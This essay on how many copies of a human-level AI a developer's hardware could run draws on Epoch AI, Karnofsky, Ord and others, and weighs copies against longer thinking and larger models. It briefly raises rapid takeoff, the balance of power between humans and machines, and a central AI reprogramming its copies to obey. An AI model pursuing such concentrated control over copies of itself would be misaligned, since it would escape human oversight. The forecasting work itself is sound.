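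Tomasik also concedes that the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them are perhaps the strongest reasons to expect a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers. Given enough hardware, an AI could copy itself until its copies did far more thinking than all human experts. Following Hanson, he suspects that this might bring only a one-time jump in output, but he thinks even one jump could radically change the balance of power between humans and machines. He also guesses that AI research would go at least ten times faster with 10 to 50 times the funding. If extra funding had the same effect as extra researchers, λ would be at least 0.59.

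Tomasik's fifty AIs, Hall's accountant and the comparison with a scientific institute therefore show only that a developer would need a lot of copies. Suppose the institute has 5,000 scientists and a λ of 0.7, and each copy is as able as one scientist. If the copies' λ is 0.5, the developer would need about 150,000 copies to match the institute, and might be able to afford them. If it is 0.2, the developer would need almost nine trillion. Lambert's and Naam's arguments matter more because they concern the exponent, λ, and Naam suspects that harder problems may have no fixed exponent.

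Diminishing returns alone do not make progress slow. One commenter under *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* observes that researchers have found diminishing returns in many periods, including the centuries when technology advanced most. People compensated by adding resources. Copying AIs could do the same if the number of copies grew fast enough.

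### Four points of disagreement

The two sides disagree about how many copies the hardware allows, how much each copy adds, whether the copies stay united, and what research needs besides minds.

Tomasik's fifty copies and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions differ by a factor of several million. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much computing power one copy needs. If a human-level mind needs a whole data centre, a developer may never have enough copies for diminishing returns to matter much.

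How much each added mind helps depends on the task. Patel imagines firms doing many kinds of work at once, whereas Lambert and Naam focus mainly on one hard goal, building better AI. Both views could be right if copies are very good at running a large business but much worse at making new discoveries.

Some sceptics are quite optimistic that copies would stay united. Tomasik points out that a computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so he thinks a central AI would be unlikely to lose power through internal rebellion. Trammell expects that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will not be tempted to leave and found a competitor. But the similarity that might keep copies loyal could also lead them to make the same mistakes, and a developer that made them more varied might make them less united.

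Finally, research may need things that no number of minds can supply. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Free copies of every physicist at Los Alamos would have saved very little. The 4% understates the value of thinking, because scientists and engineers also had to design the plants. In medicine, research is often limited by time. Better researchers might choose more promising cancer drugs to test, but patients could still take years to respond.

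## How many copies the available hardware could run

Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies comes from a short calculation. A developer that has just trained a human-level AI also has the computers that trained it, and can use them to run copies:

copies = training compute / (inference compute per copy per second × seconds run)

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. In a footnote to his Cold Takes article, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

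Both inputs are based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecast how much computation a transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, which is early by the report's estimates. His figure for the computation needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but well within its margin of error.

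### From fifty copies to 300 million

Estimates of the computing power needed to run a human-level mind differ enormously. The post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of that year could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, after developers had spent a few years making the software efficient. Its argument starts from the brain, where 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross synapses every second. If each signal is equivalent to about one operation, 10^14 FLOP per second should be more than enough.

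The same post reports a much higher figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median estimate from 108 forecasters was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. That estimate is for an AI that matches humans on a less demanding test, five years after its first demonstration.

Training runs are also still some way below the scale Karnofsky assumes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many copies a developer could run for a year if a training run of either size had produced a human-level AI.

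| Compute to run one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies from a 10^30 FLOP training run | Copies from a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 317 million | 160,000 |
| 10^15 (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million | 16,000 |
| 3 × 10^17 (Metaculus forecasters) | 106,000 | 53 |

Given the forecasters' figure and a training run the size of Grok 4's, the developer could run about as many copies as Tomasik imagines. These two uncertain inputs are enough to explain the whole gap between his number and Karnofsky's.

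The formula counts total computation, so the number of copies running at one time also depends on how quickly the developer uses that computation. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the likely number of human-level AIs, gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. Computers that perform 10^30 FLOP in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion of Karnofsky's copies at once. If the developer rents its computers, it must pay for them again after training ends. Investors would probably pay at least as much to run a working system as they had paid to train it, when success was uncertain.

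### Why larger training runs allow more copies

Tom Davidson made a similar estimate for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and *Counting AGIs* sets out his steps. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of words that average about three-quarters of a word.

1. Training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so OpenAI's hardware performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
2. Writing one token takes about two operations per weight. For a model with 500 billion weights, that is 10^12 FLOP.
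3. The hardware could therefore write about three million tokens per second.
4. If a human-speed copy writes ten tokens per second, OpenAI could run 300,000 copies.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text, while generating text takes two operations per weight for each token. The computation used to train a model on ten trillion tokens is therefore enough to generate about 30 trillion, whatever the model's size.

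A common rule for using training compute efficiently is to increase the number of weights and the amount of training text in proportion. Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute gives ten times the weights and ten times the text. Generating each token then takes ten times as much compute, but the hardware is a hundred times as powerful, so it can run ten times as many copies. On this basis, Davidson expected OpenAI to be able to run three million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

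Developers have since changed how they use compute. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, far fewer than the five trillion in Davidson's extrapolation. Each token therefore takes less compute than he expected, but the model may write many thousands of tokens before it answers.

The link between larger training runs and more copies is weaker if new models use more tokens for each task. If a new model can write ten times as many tokens on its developer's hardware but needs ten times as many for each task, the developer can complete no more tasks than before. Toby Ord argues that much recent training increases the number of tokens used per task. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the behaviour that succeeded is strengthened. According to Ord, it improves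 models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer outputs, which also makes them more expensive to run.

### Counting agents from the chips already sold

One way to estimate the number of copies is to divide the number of tokens per second that a group of chips can generate by the number that one working agent generates. This estimate is based on present systems, so it does not require a guess about how much computation a brain does.

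Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation, could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights that was then the most capable model anyone could download. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Exact copies of a model need much less hardware time per copy when they run together, because they share some of the work. To write each token, a rack of 72 chips has to read the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes in this case, but it can use a single reading for every request it is serving. In an idealised version of the calculation, serving 870 short requests together takes only about 50% longer than serving one. A developer that gave its agents different weights, to make them more varied, would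 lose part of this saving.

Copies working on different tasks cannot share their memory of those tasks. A model stores a record of the text it is working with and reads that record for every new token. Longer texts need larger records, which fill the chips' memory and take longer to read. Adding requests stops raising a rack's total output at about 870 requests when each involves 8,000 tokens of text, but at about 130 when each involves 25,000.

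This matters for agents because they keep returning to long records of their own work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* describes data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. More than 85% of the agents' tokens there came from stored text that a model had already processed. These tokens cost far less than new ones but still take up memory.

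After adjusting its calculation to fit 111 measured runs, Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the text. It treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users find acceptable, and the table uses that speed for each agent.

The table also gives figures for a single large data centre. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026. The Blackwell chips therefore accounted for about six million H100 equivalents, and a site of Blackwell chips with New Carlisle's computing power could run about 12% as many agents as all the Blackwell chips together.

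| Text each agent works with | Agents on all Blackwell chips | Agents in one large data centre | If each needs 10 times more tokens | If each needs 100 times more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 570 million | 67 million | 6.7 million | 670,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 170 million | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 14 million | 1.7 million | 170,000 | 17,000 |

The last two columns count agents by the work they do. An agent that generates tokens at the same speed but needs ten times as many for the same job takes ten times as long, so it counts as a tenth of an agent.

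According to Epoch AI's study of digital workers, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a METR software task that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour. It would finish the tasks that need the fewest tokens slightly faster than a person and take about eight hours over those that need the most, so the "10 times" column is realistic for some work that agents already do.

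Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 wrote about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. An estimate based on the METR tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated seven million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 FLOP per second sometimes attributed to a human brain would have given only about 100,000.

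The seven million count as workers only on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI points out that people still do many things that current systems cannot, however much inference compute they use. Its estimate is therefore of the workforce the hardware could support if a model that needed as little compute to run as GPT-5 reached human level.

### What if the first human-level AI is very expensive?

Patel's claim that one more top engineer would cost pennies is not yet true of the best models. In spring 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens written, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. An agent writing 35 tokens per second would therefore cost about 50 cents an hour with Kimi and almost $4 with GPT-5.5, plus the cost of the text it read.

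Agents doing research can cost much more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each agent in an experiment with automated safety researchers. At that rate, running one agent nonstop for a year would cost about $190,000. That may be cheaper than employing several people to cover the same hours, but a million such agents would cost $190 billion a year.

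The first human-level AI might be even more expensive. At its highest setting, the preview version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At $3,000 per task, that budget would pay for only about 1,500 tasks an hour. A human-level AI this expensive would not give its developer a huge workforce, and Karnofsky's scenario would look much less plausible.

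However, the cost of a given ability usually falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months.

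Developers can reduce the cost of running AI by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and using better software and chips. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a $3,000 task would cost between $30 and $120 after two years, and Anthropic's budget would cover at least 38,000 such tasks an hour.

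An earlier Epoch AI analysis found much faster declines, of 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. The reply to Ord relies less on those figures because they leave out reasoning models and may reflect models that do better on standard tests than in practice. Even the five- to tenfold rate could be too optimistic for human-level agents, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle, and a model below some minimum size may never become a good general agent.

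The cost of old abilities can fall while bills for new ones rise. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that the price of tokens had fallen while companies' total spending on AI was growing. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that the inference cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. Epoch AI also expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive if demand keeps growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold.

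A high initial price would therefore probably delay a large population of copies rather than prevent one. If the first human-level AI cost a hundred times too much to run in large numbers, a five- to tenfold annual fall in cost would make it affordable in two to three years. That delay would give rival developers time to catch up and governments time to respond. Neither would have much chance to do so if hundreds of millions of copies appeared as soon as training finished.

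### How many agents companies actually run together

Developers run far fewer agents together than their hardware could support. Anthropic reports roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform, and OpenAI has used 10,000 in a single run. If Anthropic's agents each wrote 35 tokens per second and worked with 128,000 tokens of text, they would need about 2% of the large data centre in the table. At $22 an hour each, running them continuously would cost $5.8 billion a year, or about 14% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in late 2026. The real share of spending may be smaller, because the agents may not all be busy at once and $22 an hour probably includes a profit margin.

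Hardware therefore doesn't seem to limit these collectives to tens of thousands of agents, unless the agents use far more tokens than the table assumes. If each agent needed a hundred times as many, the same data centre could run only 17,000. Otherwise, the likelier limits are how much companies are willing to spend and how much useful work they can find for the agents to do at the same time, which was Lambert's concern.

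Companies also need their chips for other things. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on serving its models, according to Epoch AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* guesses that an AI company uses about 60% of its compute for customers, 30% for training the next model and 10% for experiments. The chips to run copies that do research have to come from one of these uses. The article argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, a developer should run no copies unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers. That conclusion is too strong for a company that can divert chips from serving customers instead, although it would lose revenue.

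### What another year of chips and power adds

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, Tomasik's sudden fifty-fold increase in hardware would take a little over three years. Growth may be slowing, since the computing power sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

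Capacity for running agents has recently grown faster than raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that this capacity rose 4.6-fold while the chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold. The capacity measure estimates how many requests the chips could serve at once if each agent already had 262,000 tokens of stored text, so it reflects memory and the speed of connections between chips.

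Much of that gain came from one design change and may not recur. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, says that a GB300 has eight times the capacity for agents of an H200, from the previous generation. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to bring only about a 2.2-fold gain per chip. These figures are also modelled, and in a test with Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

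Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many chips manufacturers can build with the high-speed memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using today's most capable models. Working nonstop, the agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, more than ten times as many.

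Customers might not pay for so many copies. Li and Bye calculate that if companies sold 20% of this computing power at current prices, they would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The agents might then have too little paid work, although a developer could use the spare chips to speed up its own research.

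A developer could not simply order a hundred times more hardware once its AI reached human level. Advanced chips need high-speed memory and specialised packaging, and four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Building a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

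The developer might gain more by acquiring chips that others already own, since most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. *Counting AGIs* doubts that the developer could easily get them, because rival firms would be competing for them and a government running the project might forbid outside data centres for security reasons. The essay also considers a war over Taiwan, which could interrupt chip production and limit the number of copies to what existing hardware could run.

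Electricity may become the tightest limit around the end of the decade. The world's AI chips needed more than ten gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses. New Carlisle alone has about 1.1 gigawatts. Using Epoch AI's projection code, *Counting AGIs* finds that the largest possible training run could grow fourfold a year until 2029, triple in 2030, when power becomes the limiting factor, and grow by only about 60% in 2031.

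More efficient chips would let a developer run more agents on the same amount of electricity. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 on a test that replays recorded coding work. This is a best-case figure from the company that sells the chips, but even a much smaller gain would help a developer that could not get more power.

The number of copies a single developer can run depends on its spending and the cost of each copy. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. If the cost of a given ability also fell five- to tenfold, the company could afford 20 to 40 times as many copies of an equally able model after one year. Those copies would do about 4.5 to 6 times as much research with a parallel exponent of 0.5, or 8 to 13 times as much with an exponent of 0.7.

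The developer could also use its hardware to run fewer copies at a higher speed. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* scenario, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. If halving the speed doubled the number of copies, the same chips could run 50 million copies at human speed.

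## Making one mind faster or larger instead

A developer can also use its hardware to make one mind faster, let it think longer about each task, or train a larger one. An organisation has far fewer options with its staff. A laboratory that receives a hundred times its usual grant can't make its best chemist think a hundred times faster or enlarge her brain. It can give her longer to finish a project, but only until she retires. If AI developers can do these things at a reasonable cost, it matters less how well large groups of copies work together.

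### Why more chips do not make a copy much faster

A language model can process every token of a question in parallel, but it must finish each token of its answer before starting the next, according to the computing magazine ACM Queue. A thousand chips working on one answer can therefore only share the work of producing each token, rather than each writing a separate part of the answer.

Sharing that work takes time. A neural network's layers run in order, because each layer needs the results of the one before it. If several chips share a layer, they have to combine their results before starting the next. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how fast a model can generate text at a given cost per token. Each token takes time for arithmetic, reading the weights from memory, sending data between chips, and latency, a fixed delay that occurs however little data the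 chips exchange.

Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic and reading from memory, but not the latency of communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the same research, one common method of combining results on a server of Nvidia H100 chips takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If a model has 100 layers and its chips combine results twice in each, the delays add up to at least six milliseconds per token. With this method, the model could not write more than about 167 tokens per second, however many chips it used. Without latency, a developer could quadruple a model's speed every time it doubled the cost per token.

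Epoch AI also gives two rough rules for models that use all their weights for every token. A model with four times as many weights writes about half as fast, and doubling a model's speed takes chips that read from memory eight times as fast. Speculative decoding can also double the speed, at no extra cost. A method that uses less compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass.

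Large models commonly write about 100 tokens per second. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, cites a test in which a 70-billion-weight model wrote 1,500 tokens per second on specialised chips made by Cerebras, and argues that 2025 technology was still far from the physical limits. If a human-speed copy writes ten tokens per second, as Davidson assumed, these rates are 10 and 150 times human speed. But any extra tokens a model needs for the same job reduce this advantage, and the 70-billion-weight model is much smaller than the best models.

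Faster copies also cost more per token, because the operator spreads the model over more chips and serves fewer requests together. OpenAI began offering customers this trade-off in autumn 2026 with an "Ultrafast" mode, which thezvi describes in *AI #188* as faster but expensive.

Long tasks slow a copy down too. In the standard design, doubling the length of the text can quadruple the total computation needed to process earlier text. Epoch AI found in tests that this slowdown was much weaker in Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models than in OpenAI's GPT models, probably because Anthropic had changed how its models process earlier text.

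### What a longer think buys

OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024 with a graph of its scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The scores rose with the amount of inference compute the model used, in close to a straight line. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord warns that this line looks more impressive than it is. Each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so the scores rise only logarithmically with compute.

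Ord compares this graph with results from "Large Language Monkeys", a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and kept the best answer. Those results also formed nearly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80%. It is hard to tell from the shape alone whether a model is thinking longer or trying repeatedly. Ord guesses that o1 did better than repeated attempts, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so outsiders couldn't check.

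OpenAI's o3, the reasoning model that followed o1, seemed to make a huge advance on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. Versions of o1 had scored between 8% and 32%, while o3 scored 76% at a low-compute setting and 88% at a high-compute one. However, the low-compute setting used more than ten times as much compute as the version of o1 that used the least, and the high-compute setting used more than a thousand times as much. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles. The scores therefore don't show how much better o3 would be than o1 with equal compute.

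The two o3 results do compare the same model at different costs. Raising spending from about $20 to $3,000 per puzzle, a 150-fold increase, added 12 percentage points to its score, or between five and six for each tenfold increase. Ord (2025) reported that the test's organisers had raised their estimate for the cheap setting to $200, and he presumed that the expensive one had cost $30,000. Both settings would then be ten times as expensive, but the gain per tenfold increase would be the same. The gain may look small partly because o3 already solved most of the puzzles at the cheap setting.

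In October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separated the benefit of training a model to reason from the benefit of letting it reason for longer. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he assumes it was trained from. He first estimated how much better the new model did when both wrote answers of the same length, then how much more it gained from writing longer ones.

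| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share of total gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition papers) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The percentages agree with the point gains that Ord reads from his graphs. On MATH, the model gained its 28 points by using up to 30 times as many tokens, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. That is more than three times the rate for o3 on ARC-AGI, so the return to thinking time varies.

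The evidence covers only one pair of models from one company. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI used the same pair and suggested that longer reasoning accounted for about half the gain. Ord's estimate is higher partly because he allows for the new model writing about twice as much as the old one even with its reasoning switched off.

People may benefit more from extra time than models do. Ord reproduces a 2024 METR graph in which human experts' scores on machine-learning research tasks rose more steeply with extra time than AI models' scores did. Models have improved greatly since then. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that earlier models could make good use of extra thinking only up to the largest amount they had used on a task in training, but that some models now keep improving far beyond that amount. He calls this "compute extrapolation" and expects developers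 to extend it further.

A model's context also limits how long it can think without losing detail. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can work with a million tokens at once. After that, it has to replace its earlier work with a summary, and Ord guesses that each further increase in thinking then helps somewhat less. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that dividing a task among many agents could get round the limit. Ten agents could each write 900,000 tokens without filling their contexts, but they would have to rely on summaries of one another's work. Ord thinks this may not differ much from one agent relying on a summary of its own work.

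Logarithmic returns would matter less if a little more ability occasionally made a large difference. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. If so, a company might willingly pay a thousand times as much for a few extra points of ability. The post leaves open whether such thresholds are common.

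### What a larger model buys

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares training a model to sending an employee to school and university, and inference to the time that employee spends on a job. A larger model, like an expensive education, is therefore most attractive when a developer plans to use it heavily.

Training has also had steeply diminishing returns. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, a stage called pre-training. According to Ord, halving the error in these predictions takes about a million times as much compute. At that rate, ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. He adds in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given error by about a factor of three a year, without changing how steeply the compute needed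 rises with each further improvement.

A small reduction in error can still come with a large change in what a model can do. GPT-3 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-3. GPT-4 was so much better than its predecessor that researchers had to create new tests for it. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but press reports said OpenAI was disappointed with it. The company released it with little publicity, said it was not a frontier model, and soon announced plans to withdraw it. Ord takes this as a sign that pre-training had begun to yield less, perhaps because developers were running out of good text, but he acknowledges that some users found the model impressive.

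Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, but developers have changed training methods, thinking time and model sizes together, so we can't tell from this progress how much size contributed.

A developer can also spend more on reinforcement learning without making the model larger. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. In one set of OpenAI results discussed in his *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a 10,000-fold increase in this training raised a model's score from about 26% to 88%. He also expected o1 to need about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much of this training, and OpenAI's graph matched his prediction. Epoch AI replies that his estimate is based on little data.

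A larger model is a new mind rather than an enlarged copy of the old one. After training it for months, the developer still has to find out what it can do and whether it behaves as intended. The new model can use notes written by copies of the old one, but not their weights or internal states, which won't fit a network of a different size.

### Three ways to use a hundred times the hardware

If a developer's hardware grows a hundredfold, it can run 100 times as many copies of its model. It can instead let each existing copy think 100 times longer, or train a larger model.

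If a copy does 100 times as much thinking but writes no faster, a one-day task takes 100 days. The extra hardware lets the developer keep 100 such attempts going at once, so it can still finish one a day on average, but the first answer arrives only after those 100 days.

Under the training rule Davidson used, the larger model would have ten times as many weights, and the developer could still generate ten times as many tokens in total as before. By Epoch AI's rough rule, each copy would generate tokens about a third as fast as a copy of the smaller model.

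| Use of the hardware | Time until the first result | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies | One day | A task that divides into many separate parts |
| One copy thinking 100 times longer | 100 days, or less on faster chips | A long chain of reasoning |
| A larger model | Months of training, then the time for the task | A problem the present model never solves |

Searching 100,000 medical papers for reports of a side effect can be split among copies of an AI. If one copy can search 1,000 papers a day, it would need 100 days, while 100 copies would need one day. A larger model might make fewer mistakes, but the copies would finish the search long before it was ready.

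A mathematical proof may need 100 steps that each depend on the last. A hundred copies can check each step or explore alternatives, but they can't begin the fiftieth step until one of them has finished the forty-ninth. If one copy could work through all the steps in 100 days, running it five times faster would cut that to 20, though each token would probably cost more.

Many problems fall between these two. If Ord's estimate of the parallel exponent, which Clark (2026) discusses in *Import AI 475*, holds for a team of this size, using 100 agents helps only as much as giving one agent 10 to 25 times as many tokens. At the MATH test's rate of 19 points per tenfold increase, the team would gain 19 to 27 points and the single copy would gain 38, unless the score reached its ceiling first, but the team would have its answer 99 days earlier.

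If the present model has never solved a problem, how much more copies would help depends on whether its chance of success is tiny or zero. If each attempt has a 1% chance and someone can recognise a correct answer, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, that falls to about 1%. The developer may not be able to tell from testing whether the chance is tiny or zero, because even with a 1% chance per attempt, all 100 would fail 37% of the time.

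Longer thinking helps if the model has failed because the solution has too many steps, but it may not help if the model lacks an idea that the solution needs. Someone who has worked on a problem for 20 years without success may not solve it in 40, although a more able person might solve it in a month. In that case a larger or better-trained model has the best chance, but the developer has to pay for the training before it can be sure of success. It might reasonably try a long run of its present model first, especially if that model has the ability Tillman describes.

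### Combining the three

Shulman points out in his interview with Patel that a developer can use extra compute to train larger AIs or let them search more deeply, as well as to run more copies of the same AI. His example of search is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which used a neural network to help examine possible sequences of moves and could look further ahead with more compute. Copies can also vote on an answer, which makes up for some of their individual weaknesses. A developer could therefore use many copies to find promising approaches, spend more thinking time on the best ones, and train the next model on what the copies discover.

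The reply is that each method becomes less productive as the developer uses more of it. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests dividing compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in proportion to how much ability each adds when its compute doubles. He offers 3:1:2 as a possible ratio. If the returns are logarithmic, this can be written as

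ability = 3 log₂(P) + log₂(R) + 2 log₂(I) + a constant

where P, R and I are the compute spent on each. The best division gives half the budget to P, a sixth to R and a third to I, because a little more compute then adds the same ability wherever the developer spends it. Doubling the whole budget adds six units of ability, twice as much as doubling pre-training alone. But the next six units require another doubling, so combining the methods raises the returns without stopping them from diminishing.

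Ord thinks that adding compute will eventually contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, and expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. He acknowledges that developers may keep finding new ways to use compute as the old ones yield less. Each would then have diminishing returns, but overall progress would continue, as it did with the successive technologies behind Moore's Law.

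Test scores may also be a poor guide to what extra ability is worth. In the same thread, Ben West discusses OpenAI's argument that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. He notes that a model able to do tasks twice as long may be more than twice as valuable, so further expansion could stay profitable even as costs rise. OpenAI's graphs show revenue and compute both roughly tripling each year. Ord suspects that revenue determines how much compute the company can afford, and doubts that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought ten times the revenue.

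## What research organisations gain from adding people

A research organisation grows mainly by hiring, and economists have tried to measure how much each extra researcher adds. Their estimates of λ vary much more than Ord's comparison between AI agents and human teams suggests. This is partly because it is hard to tell whether researchers are getting in one another's way or working on harder problems.

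### More researchers for the same progress

For almost fifty years, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of male graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. They define research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by this number. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The size of the fall depends on whose spending they include. It is eightfold with a narrower definition of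 chip research, and 347-fold for Intel alone, which was tiny in 1971.

The same pattern appears across the American economy. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled, and by about 5% a year in research on crop yields.

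### Crowding or harder ideas?

Adding researchers to a problem can reduce how much each one discovers, because they get in one another's way. Discoveries also become harder once the easy ones have been made, even for a researcher working alone. Cutting the number of researchers would relieve the crowding, but the remaining discoveries would still be hard to make.

The steady doubling of chip density fits either explanation. If λ is 1, 18 times as many researchers did 18 times as much effective research, so each doubling became 18 times harder. If λ is 0.5, they did only about 4.2 times as much, so each doubling became about 4.2 times harder.

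If a developer put a thousand new copies to work in a research field, crowding would reduce how much they contributed from the first day. The copies would slow down further only as the field advanced and new ideas became harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1 in their main results and also test 0.75. They suggest λ may be lower in the short run. An organisation that doubled its research staff within a year might duplicate a lot of work and have to hire less able people, but it could avoid some of this by growing gradually. A population of copies that doubled in a week would have very little time to reorganise.

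### How economists estimate λ

Economists separate crowding from harder ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. He had noticed that the United States employed far more scientists and engineers than in the early 1950s without its productivity growing any faster. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation as

growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

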